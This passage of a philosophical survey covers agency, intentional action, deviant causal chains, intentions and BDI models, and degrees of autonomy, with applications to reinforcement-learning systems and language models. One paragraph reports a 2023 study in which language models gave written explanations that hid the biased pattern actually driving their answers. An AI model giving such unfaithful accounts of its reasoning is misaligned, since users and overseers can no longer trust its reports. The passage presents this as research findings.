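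Hamidi and Deacon look for one in autogenesis, Deacon's theory of life's origin, which combines two chemical processes. In reciprocal catalysis, molecules speed up one another's production. In self-assembly, molecules join up to form a container. Either process alone uses up its materials and stops. But if the catalysis also produces the molecules that form the container, a container tends to form where the catalysis is fastest, and it encloses the catalysts before they can run out of control. If the container breaks, the catalysis can start again and rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon think that this unit of container and catalysts would have a minimal form of agency, because it produces the limits that preserve it and can succeed or fail at persisting. They also think that heredity could develop from this process, with molecules such as DNA later taking over part of its organisation.

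Hamidi and Deacon say that they have not shown how anything similar would work in a brain, and that minimal agency is not enough for a theory of human agency, though they claim it is a necessary part of one. Their argument moves between how norms first arose and what norms consist in, and only the second determines whether a given machine has any. Suppose a chemist assembled a working bacterium from its ingredients. It would have no ancestors, but it would need food as much as any other bacterium, and it would have the same norms if self-maintenance produces norms at all. Hamidi and Deacon can accept this, since they say that engineers might reproduce the mechanism in other materials. But it also means that a designed thing can have goals of its own.

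### Acting against one's own survival

If an agent's norms come from what keeps it in existence, it is puzzling that agents sometimes do things that kill them. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. Hamidi and Deacon can explain this because they say a living thing's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to reproduce. The 2009 definition has more difficulty, since it doesn't mention reproduction and the journey destroys the fish. One could treat the species as the agent, but the individual fish makes the journey.

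Barandiaran and colleagues' definition requires only that an action help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. In people, these can include habits and a coherent way of behaving, as well as the processes that keep the body alive. Smoking maintains a smoker's habit because each cigarette makes the next one more likely. A hunger striker keeps up a commitment for weeks while her body wastes away. Both can therefore count as agents even though they are damaging their health.

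This allows for self-destructive action but creates a new difficulty. If a self-maintaining habit is enough to give someone a norm, then a smoker who is desperate to stop violates one of his own norms whenever he refuses a cigarette. He would probably say that the norm belongs to the habit and not to him. Whether he is right depends on which motives he endorses, and the definition doesn't settle this, since both the habit and his efforts to break it could be self-maintaining processes in the same person.

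The hardest case is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. He knows that every process that makes him up, including his habits and commitments, will stop within seconds. He may keep his character intact until the end, but he could have kept it for much longer if he had stood further away. His jump is a very clear example of action, and what he believed about the grenade and wanted for his friends explains it.

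## Acting for reasons and planning

The soldier's beliefs and desires explain why he jumped, but the perception, action and goal model does not include them. It may therefore be unable to distinguish a movement someone makes for a reason from one that merely turns out well.

The Stanford entry *Agency* describes a standard conception of action, on which every action is intentional under some description and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. The standard theory of action adds that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action must make it reasonable from the person's point of view and cause it in the right way.

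Davidson held both views. Anscombe held the first, but she explained intentional action through the question "Why?", asked as a request for a reason. In her example, a man moves his arms up and down because he is operating a pump. He is operating it because he wants to supply a house with water, and he is supplying the water because it is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. If he hadn't known that he was pumping water, he wouldn't have been pumping it intentionally.

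The man's answers put his movements into an order of means and ends, and Anscombe thought that his action has this order only because he understands it. A policy that outputs "arm up" and "arm down" contains no such order. A reward function could give the movements a high score, but it would give them the same score if the man did not know what was in the water.

### Why a reason has to be a cause

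Davidson argued in 1963 that someone's reason for an action consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire would make the trip reasonable, so Larry's reason for going must do more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, which gives this example, Davidson held that the desire for a haircut and the matching belief caused Larry to go, and the desire for soda did not. Anyone who rejects this view has to explain in some other way what it means to say that Larry went because he wanted a haircut.

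Some philosophers identify the reason a person acted on by asking what the person would have done if things had been different. Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, not because it is delicious, if she would still eat it without the taste but not without the health benefits. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses a similar idea in its causal test for agents. Roughly, Mr Jones waters his lawn for a reason because he would stop if the grass didn't need it. This is convenient for AI because the test can be applied without deciding whether a system has beliefs. But it doesn't help when either of two reasons would have been enough. If Larry would have made the same trip for either the haircut or the soda alone, removing one makes no difference to where he goes, even though he may have been thinking only of the haircut.

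### The climber

Davidson also saw that a movement isn't intentional just because a belief and desire caused it. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hand opens. They make letting go reasonable, but he doesn't let go intentionally.

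Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson's 1963 account gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. One can add that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", but it is hard to say what that means. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

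Unlike the walker who flinched at a wasp and had no reason to leave the cliff, the climber has a reason to let go. Adding beliefs and desires to the AI model therefore wouldn't be enough to distinguish whether he let go from nerves or on purpose. If a modeller lists "open hand" as an action, the climber's observations and output could be the same in both cases.

However, a policy covers more than one situation. This helps with some of the proposed solutions, such as those of Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, who require an intentional movement to be sensitive to what the situation demands. The table compares the two ways of letting go.

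| What the climber notices | Deliberate release | Nervous release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | opens his hand | hand opens |
| The rope is sticking to his glove | opens his hand and shakes off the rope | hand opens, and the rope stays |
| A latch fastens the rope to his hips | undoes the latch as well, or gives up | hand opens, and the other man's weight stays on him |

These are two different policies, so the AI model can represent this much of the difference. Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, discusses Schlosser's similar suggestion that the climber's desire causes the loosening but the loosening isn't responsive to the desire. Harry Frankfurt held that an agent has to guide a movement as it happens. A policy with short turns can represent this guidance too, because a guided hand adjusts from one turn to the next.

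Sensitivity may still not be enough. Suppose the climber has a brain implant, and a stranger uses it to read his wishes and move his hand exactly as he would have moved it. Whatever happens to the rope, the hand moves as it would in a deliberate release, but it seems to be the stranger who lets go. If a microchip replaced the stranger, many people would think of it as a repaired nerve and say that the climber let go. His policy is the same whether a healthy nerve, a stranger or a chip moves his hand, so we can't tell from the policy who acted.

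A causal chain can also go wrong after an action. In a case from Chisholm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as consequential deviance, a man sets out to kill his uncle for an inheritance. On the way he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He drove intentionally but didn't kill his uncle intentionally. A common solution is to require events to follow the person's plan. A reward that depends only on whether the uncle dies would be the same for this accident as for a murder, so a modeller would have to include the plan in the state to tell them apart.

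*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) extends causal models to questions about intentions. It treats what happened as the result of an intentional intervention and relates it to what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. If an investigator already knows that someone acted deliberately, this could help them work out what the person was trying to achieve. But the method assumes an agent who is aware of the situation and has a goal, so it doesn't show whether the climber's hand opened because he chose to open it.

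### Two systems that press the same lever

Two systems can also make the same choices for different reasons when both are working properly. Suppose pressing a lever gives food worth 10 and pulling a chain gives sugar worth 8. One system stores a value for each action, 10 for the lever and 8 for the chain, but not what the action produces. The other stores what each action produces and, separately, what food and sugar are worth, and calculates each action's value from these before choosing. Both systems press the lever every time.

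Now suppose the food becomes worthless. Both systems find this out somewhere else, where there is no lever to press, and then return.

| | Lever and chain before | Choice before | Lever and chain after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores action values | 10 and 8 | lever | 10 and 8 | lever |
| Computes from outcomes | 10 and 8 | lever | 0 and 8 | chain |

The first system will eventually learn. If each press moves the lever's stored value a tenth of the way towards the value of the food it has just produced, the stored value falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. The first system therefore presses three times for worthless food before it tries the chain, whereas the second switches at once.

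Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first method model-free and the second model-based. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a standard reinforcement learning textbook's section on this comparison. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a test of this kind on rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters made the pellets unappealing to some of the rats by following them with an injection that caused nausea. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets, even though no pellets came during the test. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing, as a model-free system would.

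Like the two thermostats, these systems have different agent functions, but nobody could have told them apart by their earlier behaviour. To explain the difference, we need to know that one system stores the value of food separately from the value of pressing the lever. That is a fact about the agent program, which Russell and Norvig's definition leaves open. It also helps us predict what the systems will do in new cases. If the sugar became worthless and the food didn't, knowing how the systems work would let us calculate the effect on each, whereas we could only guess it from their earlier choices.

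An engineer could give the first system an extra rule for worthless food, much like the thermostat's spare rule, and further rules for other changes in value. With enough rules, it would always make the same choices as the second system. A realist about goals would object to it for the same reason they object to the stored list of moves for noughts and crosses.

### Whether a planner acts for reasons

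Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system learns to match correct answers to examples, such as labels to photographs. In reinforcement learning, it can also learn the instrumental value of its actions. For example, a robot may learn to pass up a small reward and fetch a key that will let it reach a larger reward later. Both systems at the lever could be agents by this standard, since both learned from rewards.

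Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. The argument has four steps:

1. Given a system's goals, facts about what its actions lead to can count in favour of those actions.
2. A model-based system represents such facts, along with the value of different states.
3. It uses these representations to choose what to do.
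4. So it acts on the basis of facts that favour its actions, which is what acting for reasons is.

At the lever, the relevant fact is that the chain gives sugar. The second system represents this fact and pulls the chain because of it, whereas the first system never represents what the chain gives.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this shows only goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain predicts where various movements would take the hand and corrects the movement on the way. They can't reflect on these predictions and usually don't notice them. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for a reason, each small correction might count as an intentional action. Dung thinks that the reasons must belong to the agent, and adds two conditions to Butlin's:

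- The agent has beliefs. It has information that it can combine with other information and with different motives, that has some internal structure, such as parts standing for objects and properties, and that it can revise in the light of new evidence.
- The agent can reflect on its reasons. It can represent them as reasons, consider them, and endorse or reject them.

Dung uses Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief, partly because it doesn't assume that beliefs must be exactly like human ones. The second system at the lever partly fits this account, because it would still have the information that the chain gives sugar even if sugar became worthless. But its table has only two entries, so it has very little structure. Dung thinks it conceivable that some present or near-future model-based systems have beliefs in this sense.

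Dung claims that beliefs and reflection are together sufficient for intentional agency, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Reflection seems too much to require. A two-year-old who drags a stool across the kitchen to reach some biscuits seems to move it for a reason, although she can't yet ask herself whether the reason is a good one. According to *Two kinds of purposive action*, an animal can act reasonably while caring only about the outcome, whereas someone who acts for reasons in a fuller sense also cares whether the action is rational, and is aware of their reasons as reasons. A defender of Butlin could say that both are ways of acting for reasons and that Dung has described the more sophisticated one. Much of the disagreement between Butlin and Dung would then be about how to use the phrase "acting for reasons".

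However, the cup is still a problem for Butlin. He has to explain why the calculation at the lever belongs to the whole system when the brain's calculation about the hand doesn't belong to the person. He could say that the calculation about the hand only serves a goal the person already has, while the calculation at the lever decides what the whole system does. But then a robot arm that contained only a copy of the brain's calculation would act for reasons, even though the same calculation in a person is not enough.

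Reflection is difficult to test for in language models because they can easily write about reasons. A model could write that it chose the chain because the food is worthless, then raise an objection and change its answer. Davidson's question about Larry also applies, since a written reason can make a choice reasonable without having caused it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sets of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but the explanations they wrote hardly ever mentioned the pattern. People make similar mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of experiments in which people seemed to give reasons they could not have acted on. So a system that gives false explanations may still sometimes act for reasons, but a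 convincing explanation is not good evidence that it does.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends systems like the first one at the lever. "System 1" is psychology's term for fast, automatic thinking. People do many things automatically that they would still call intentional, such as changing gear, so it seems too strict to require a system to calculate outcomes every time it acts. But defenders of the standard theory usually explain these cases by saying the automatic movement serves a larger intention, such as driving home. The first system at the lever has no such larger intention.

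### Modelling what would have happened

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. Davoody Beni calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that it explains why agents have so many other features in common. On this account, agency is a functional kind, which depends on what a system can do and not on what it is made of, so both living things and machines can have it.

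This is an attempt to pass the explanation test, because it identifies something that makes a system an agent. The first system at the lever doesn't meet the condition, since it has no model of outcomes. Whether the second meets it depends on what "counterfactual" means. Before it acts, the system only has to predict what each action would lead to, but in causal modelling a counterfactual usually concerns what would have happened if something in the past had been different, which can be harder to work out.

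Suppose the machine sometimes jams. When it does, neither the lever nor the chain gives anything, and the lever fails only for this reason. A rat presses the lever and gets nothing. Its general model predicts that the chain gives sugar. To realise that the chain would have given nothing this time, the rat would have to infer that the machine had jammed and apply this to the choice it didn't make. The second system can't do this, because it stores only what each action normally produces.

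If agency requires this ability, many programs that plan well are not agents. If agency requires only prediction, the definition is close to Butlin's condition for acting for reasons, but Davoody Beni applies it to agency in general. The definition would then exclude a Go program that has learned to play good moves without looking ahead. Such a program might beat one that looks ahead, so defending the definition requires a further argument that only the weaker player is an agent.

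### Intentions as more than beliefs and desires

Someone can want clean teeth, believe that this requires a visit to the dentist, and put it off for years because they never form an intention to go. In his early work, Davidson thought that having an intention consists in having a suitable desire and belief. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects this kind of reduction because "we are planning creatures" who often settle in advance what we will do. A person choosing between holidays in Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie may judge them equally desirable and still intend to go to only one, which counts against Davidson's later view that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

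Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. If someone intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating about where to go and start thinking about hotels. The intention has to be fairly stable to be useful, because she has no reason to book a hotel if she expects to change her mind. It also has to fit with her other intentions, and she needs to form intentions about the means as the trip gets closer.

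An ideal agent in the AI model might not need intentions of this kind. Suppose each holiday is worth 10 and the agent recalculates its best action every morning. Once it has paid for a hotel in Daytona Beach, going there costs less than starting again with Poughkeepsie, so it will keep to the plan without such an intention.

Bratman's theory is about agents with limited time and attention. Suppose the trip is ten days away, and each full comparison of the two holidays takes time and effort worth 1. Comparing them every morning would use up 10, as much as the holiday is worth. If there is a 5% chance of news that would make the other holiday better by 10, the daily comparisons gain 0.5 on average but use 9 more than a single comparison would, so it is better to stick to the intention. If each comparison used only 0.01, the extra time and effort would be worth 0.09, and it would make sense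 to think again every day. The basic model leaves out this time and effort, though a modeller can include it by treating each comparison as an action.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to criticise two claims it attributes to Bratman. One is that people form an intention before they plan, and that forming it ends their deliberation. The other is that forming an intention makes them stop thinking about ends and start thinking about means. The paper proposes instead that to plan is to simulate the outcomes of future decisions using a model of the environment. If so, planning is a form of deliberation, and people choose means and ends together.

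The evidence comes from tasks with several stages of choice. Suppose a player can choose a left or right door. The left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and the right door does the reverse. She goes left, happens to end up in the blue room, and learns that it gives a reward of 10, while the red room gives 2. A system that repeats whatever was just rewarded would go left again. A planner works out that going left is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 and going right is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6, so it goes right. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* reports that studies often find that choices depend on such probabilities.

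This seems a good account of choosing between two doors, but it works less well for choosing where to go on holiday. Nobody can simulate every flight, hotel and restaurant in both towns first. People have to choose a town while most of the details are open, which is why Bratman says that plans are partial. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* partly allows for this with "options", which group fine-grained actions together, such as the many small arm movements in getting a drink. But an option in reinforcement learning also has a condition for ending, and a system usually follows the option until that condition is met. A system that commits to an option and works out the details later has something very like an intention.

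Sergio Tenenbaum objects that intentions for the future are unnecessary because all intentional actions take time. Someone who is making an omelette buys eggs, breaks them and heats the pan. Rationality requires the same of these steps as of the steps of a plan, so he thinks a special state of intention adds nothing. This may be right about rationality. But if someone stops on the way to the shop to talk to a neighbour, she is still in the middle of making an omelette, even though what she is doing at that moment has nothing to do with it. Something about her must make this true, whether or not we call it an intention.

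### Belief, desire and intention in programs

AI researchers built formal models on Bratman's theory, known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) models. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

- it believes that p is false now;
- it has chosen that p will be true later;
- it will not give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

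For Cohen and Levesque, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal to believe it is about to do the action and then do it. The belief condition excludes doing the action by accident. They also define a weaker commitment, which the agent can drop if its reason for having the goal no longer holds.

These definitions can separate what someone intends from what they merely expect. A patient about to have a tooth filled may expect pain, but she doesn't intend it. If the dentist told her it wouldn't hurt, she would stop expecting pain and do nothing to bring it about. So she has a persistent goal of getting the tooth filled, but not of being in pain.

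Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs, goals and persistence, which is hard to reconcile with Bratman's view that intentions are distinct states. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead make intention a basic state alongside belief and desire. They represent each state by a set of possible worlds, and each world branches where events could go differently. They distinguish agents by how firmly they keep their intentions.

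| What the robot comes to believe | Blind commitment | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest has the coffee | drops the intention | drops it | drops it |
| There is no way to get coffee | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| The guest has left, so the robot no longer has the goal | keeps it | keeps it | drops it |

How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends partly on how quickly its world changes. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 in a simulated world where agents scored points by filling holes that appeared and disappeared. Agents that kept to their plans did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered more often did better when it changed quickly. In the holiday example too, reconsidering takes time and is worthwhile only if there is enough chance of useful news.

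In each cycle, a typical BDI program updates its beliefs from new observations, searches a library for plans that suit its beliefs and desires, and adopts one as an intention. It then carries out the next step and drops any intentions it has achieved or believes to be impossible. BDI models add an account of how an agent produces its behaviour, and they make it possible to say that an agent wanted something without intending it, or gave up too soon. They don't expand the range of possible behaviour, because a program without intentions could compute the same agent function.

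The designer stipulates much of this account by supplying the plans, deciding how committed the program will be, and choosing which data structures to call beliefs and which to call intentions. The program would run the same way if they were called "list 1" and "list 2", so the names can't be what makes them beliefs and intentions. The logic is also idealised, since in its standard versions an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. An agent that believed the axioms of arithmetic would therefore believe every theorem.

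These models don't solve the problem of the climber. In the original case, a BDI model can represent him as wanting to be rid of the weight but never intending to let go. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which he does intend to loosen his grip, and the intention unnerves him and makes his hand open. He might even feel his grip going and believe that he is about to let go, as Cohen and Levesque's definition requires. The release is still unintentional because of the way the intention caused it. A BDI program has a component that reads each intention and carries it out, and the model is built on the assumption that intentions lead to actions by this route.

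BDI models also usually include axioms that rule out inconsistent intentions, but a real system needs a way to keep its intentions consistent. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at a unified purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. For example, a language-model agent might write a plan to find the cheapest flight, then forty steps later pick an expensive one because it arrives earlier. Its designer could make it reread the plan before each step. The written plan would then function partly as an intention, but only if the model treated the priority on price as settled each time it read the plan.

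## Autonomy and agency as matters of degree

A language-model agent that rereads its plan before each step can probably work longer before a person has to correct it. An engineer might therefore call it more autonomous than an agent that loses track of its plan. A philosopher might answer that neither is autonomous, because both only carry out a user's wishes. They could agree on all the facts, since they are using "autonomous" in different senses.

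### Senses of autonomy

Operational independence is the degree to which a system works without human prompting, supervision or help. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades it for cars on a scale from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive in all conditions without a driver. At level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over.

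Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" to mean reliance on experience over built-in knowledge. A system can have a lot of autonomy in this sense and little operational independence, or a lot of independence and little autonomy. A trainee surgeon learns a great deal under close supervision, while a thermostat can run unattended for years without learning anything.

An agent governs itself when it directs its conduct by motives it endorses or policies it has adopted. A gambler may place her bets without help and may have learned all her methods from experience, but if she hates the urge that takes her back to the casino, she doesn't fully govern herself.

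A modeller can use the AI model to measure operational independence if they record which inputs and changes come from people. Suppose a robot delivers 10 parcels a day when a supervisor frees it whenever it gets stuck, and 7 without that help. It then delivers 70% as many parcels without help as with it. A worse robot that delivers 4 parcels either way scores 100%, so this ratio measures how little a robot needs people, not how well it does its job.

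We can also use the model to measure how much an agent relies on learning, by comparing it with a copy that can't learn, as with the two thermostats and the reversed heater. But we first have to choose when the agent's own experience begins. If a language model's experience begins before training, it has learned almost everything it knows. If its experience begins when a user opens a session, its weights count as built-in knowledge and it learns only from the text in that session.

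Self-governance is harder to measure, because philosophers disagree about what it consists in.

### Motives that a person disowns

Harry Frankfurt wrote in 1971 (quoted in Pomona College course notes) that persons differ from other creatures in "the structure of a person's will". Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do things. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. In particular, someone may want a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt called a creature that never wants this a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

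He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to stop to be stronger than his craving. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires about the drug, but he does not care which one wins. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict acts on a desire he would rather not act on. This would explain what the smoker who is desperate to quit means when he says that the norm of lighting another cigarette belongs to his habit and not to him.

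In 1975, Gary Watson asked why a desire should count as a person's own just because it is about another desire. The unwilling addict may want to stop only because his father nagged him for years, and may resent that influence too. A third-order desire might settle which desire is his own, but he could disown that one as well.

David Velleman (1992) thought that the possibility of disowning a motive showed a flaw in the standard theory of action. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small difference, finds himself answering more and more sharply, and leaves in anger. He later realises that old grievances had led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision had produced his sharp words. His desires, beliefs and intention caused what he said, but it may seem to him that he took no part in it. Velleman concluded that an agent's taking part requires more than attitudes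 like these. He looked for an attitude that nobody could disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether to be moved by that desire is already looking for reasons, so even an attempt to reject the desire is motivated by it.

According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, Velleman seems to switch between a desire to act for reasons and a desire to act for the best reasons. Someone who takes a third drink knowing that he ought to go home has a reason to drink it, since he enjoys the taste, but not the best reason. If the desire to act for the best reasons plays the role of the agent, then he isn't the agent of his drinking.

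Bratman agrees that the standard theory doesn't explain self-governance, but doesn't think self-governance requires an attitude that nobody could disown. He appeals instead to "self-governing policies", where a policy is a general commitment and not the rule from histories to actions that reinforcement learning calls a policy. The smoker might adopt a policy of giving his craving no weight when he decides what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Agency*, Bratman thinks such policies have the authority to speak for an agent because they help make him the same agent over time and specify which desires count as reasons. The smoker can also re-examine the policy and drop it. Bratman can answer Watson better than Frankfurt could, since the policy's authority comes from what it does in the smoker's life and not from its being about a desire. However, a woman might organise her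 life for years around never refusing her mother anything, and wish she could stop. Bratman would have to say that this wish reflects another of her policies, which conflicts with the first.

Alfred Mele replies that it is a mistake to look for an agent among the workings of the mind. Agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither, so a desire can play the part of the agent only metaphorically. A person who acts on a motive he rejects still takes part in what he does, though in a defective way. The standard theory explains what it is to act intentionally, and Mele thinks that self-control and autonomy are further achievements that it was never meant to explain. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby also gives up the search for an agent within the mind, but she rejects the standard theory too, at least as philosophers usually understand it. She wants to start from the agent's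 place in the world.

Mele seems to be right that the unwilling addict acts intentionally when he finds a dealer, haggles over the price and hides the needle from his wife. But the addict has little control over which of his motives he acts on, and how much he has may vary from day to day. So self-governance comes in degrees, and someone with very little of it can still be an agent.

In the AI model, the unwilling addict and the wanton have the same policy as long as their only choice is whether to take the drug. A defender of the model can add an option, such as a pill that removes the craving. The unwilling addict would take it, but the wanton might too, just because withdrawal hurts. With enough further options, their choices would probably differ somewhere, and the model could then represent the difference. But it would still contain only one ranking of policies, whereas the unwilling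 addict has one ranking that he acts on and another that he endorses. A modeller who already knows the endorsed ranking can use the model to measure how often and how far the addict departs from it, but can't use the model to find out which ranking he endorses.

### Between narrow and broad agency

Some accounts treat agency itself as something that varies. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria:

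- interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other;
- autonomy: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to an interaction;
- adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy here is weaker than in any of the senses above, since a swinging pendulum seems to have it. Floridi and Sanders apply the criteria at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to record. One of their examples is a machine that Donald Michie designed to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each position and coloured beads for the possible moves. Its operator adds beads for moves that led to a win and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. An observer who records a single game sees fixed rules. One who records a whole tournament sees the rules change, so the machine is adaptable at that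 level. One who also records the beads sees a fixed procedure for moving them around, so the machine is not adaptable at that level.

Kagan and colleagues had this difficulty with devices whose rule changes according to a further rule. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the level, and ask people to say which level they are using. That prevents some confusion, but it doesn't tell anyone which level to use when deciding whether the machine is an agent.

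Longin proposes a scale of agency with separate steps, each with its own criteria. The broad notion of agency, which he thinks every AI system satisfies, is at one end, and the narrow notion, which requires real beliefs and intentions, is at the other. His main candidate for a middle step is a minimal theory of mind, which psychologists proposed to explain how young children and apes can keep track of what others believe without having a full concept of belief. Suppose Anna puts a toy in a box and leaves, and someone moves the toy to a basket. A creature with a minimal theory of mind links Anna to the place where she last encountered the toy and expects her to act as if it were still there, without needing to represent her as having a false belief.

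It is unclear why a minimal theory of mind should be a step towards acting intentionally. It concerns understanding what others do, and a solitary hunter could be very good at planning its own actions without it. Longin mentions animal agency as another possible step, which requires a body, some form of subjectivity, simple intentional states and the ability to start one's own movements. A program could then meet the requirement for a minimal theory of mind without having a body, while an animal could meet the criteria for animal agency without tracking anyone's beliefs. Neither would rank above the other, so adding animal agency would make the scale branch.

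### Five dimensions

Dung gives up the single scale and describes each system by its agency profile, its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimal level, attributing goals to a system helps to predict it, because it seeks or maintains some state in many different situations. At the high level, it has goal-directed control, like the lever-pressing system that worked out what each action was worth from its outcome.
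- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system starts acting without a prompt. A highly autonomous one also learns enough to develop behaviour and goals that its designer didn't give it, as cats develop new preferences during their lives.
- Efficacy. A system has none if it only presents information to a person who then acts. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and helps, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world with no help or monitoring.
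- Planning. The minimal level is a learned sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can be worth reaching for the sake of a later one. Higher levels require coherent plans over long periods.
- Intentionality. This is the capacity to act for reasons, for which having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons are enough.

Dung considers minimal goal-directedness necessary for agency. A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't count as an agent. The other dimensions are conceptually independent of one another. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on the rest.

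Under Dung's rule, system A has more agency than system B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each dimension has three levels (none, minimal and high) and every agent is at least minimally goal-directed, there are 2 × 3⁴ = 162 possible profiles. The rule ranks only about 29% of pairs of different profiles. It may rank a larger share of the pairs we meet in practice, since abilities such as planning and reflection tend to go together.

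The dimension of autonomy combines operational independence with Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy, which concerns how much a system relies on what it has learned. A thermostat starts by itself but has learned nothing, whereas a chatbot waits for a prompt but has learned nearly everything it knows. Dung ranks the thermostat higher, because learning adds to a system's autonomy only if the system can already start by itself. Someone who cared more about learning would rank the chatbot higher. Splitting the dimension in two would avoid having to choose between them, but the rule would then rank even fewer pairs of systems.

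### A bacterium, a game player and two language models

Dung's examples of language models date from 2023, when ChatGPT did nothing until someone typed a prompt and a model without extra software could only produce text. Dung therefore attributed no autonomy or efficacy to such systems. A language model on its own still has these limits, but developers now often connect models to tools. An early example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could look at screenshots, move a cursor and click. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe it as able to carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. It still affected the world mainly through the people who read its answers, but it could also send commands directly to other programs.

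The table applies Dung's dimensions to four systems as an illustration. Dung supplies some of the levels, and the others are rough judgements. The game player is a program that learned to play a video game from its score and stores a value for each action.

| | Bacterium | Game player | Language model alone | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal, perhaps high |
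| Autonomy | minimal | minimal | none | minimal |
| Efficacy | high | low | none | low |
| Planning | none | minimal | minimal | above minimal |
| Intentionality | none | none | unclear | unclear |

The agent's autonomy score is generous because someone normally gives it a task. But it may then take many steps without another prompt, and either a person or a timer can start it. Its efficacy is low because a person usually supervises it. Its planning score is above minimal because it can work towards several objectives over a long sequence of steps. But a system might complete a long task without planning it, by dealing with each problem as it comes up.

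By Dung's rule, the tool-using agent has more agency than either the language model alone or the game player. The rule can't rank the bacterium against any of the other three, because the bacterium can't plan but acts directly on the physical world without anyone having to watch it. Nobody has settled whether the language model has any intentionality. If it has none, the game player has more agency than the language model; otherwise, neither has more.

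Many people would say that a system that can write and test software obviously has more agency than a bacterium. They may be giving planning much more weight than efficacy, or they may think that efficacy shouldn't count. Efficacy depends heavily on a system's circumstances. Disconnecting an agent's tools reduces its efficacy to nothing without changing its abilities, much as locking someone in a cell limits what she can do without affecting her mental abilities.

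### Where the accounts disagree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and they adapt its levels from the scale for self-driving cars. Goal complexity runs from pursuing a single aim directly, through breaking a goal into many subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether it acts in a simulation, only through people, or directly on the physical world. A system with slight influence on the physical world gets the same score, 3, as one with complete control of a simulation.

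They give profiles for four systems:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
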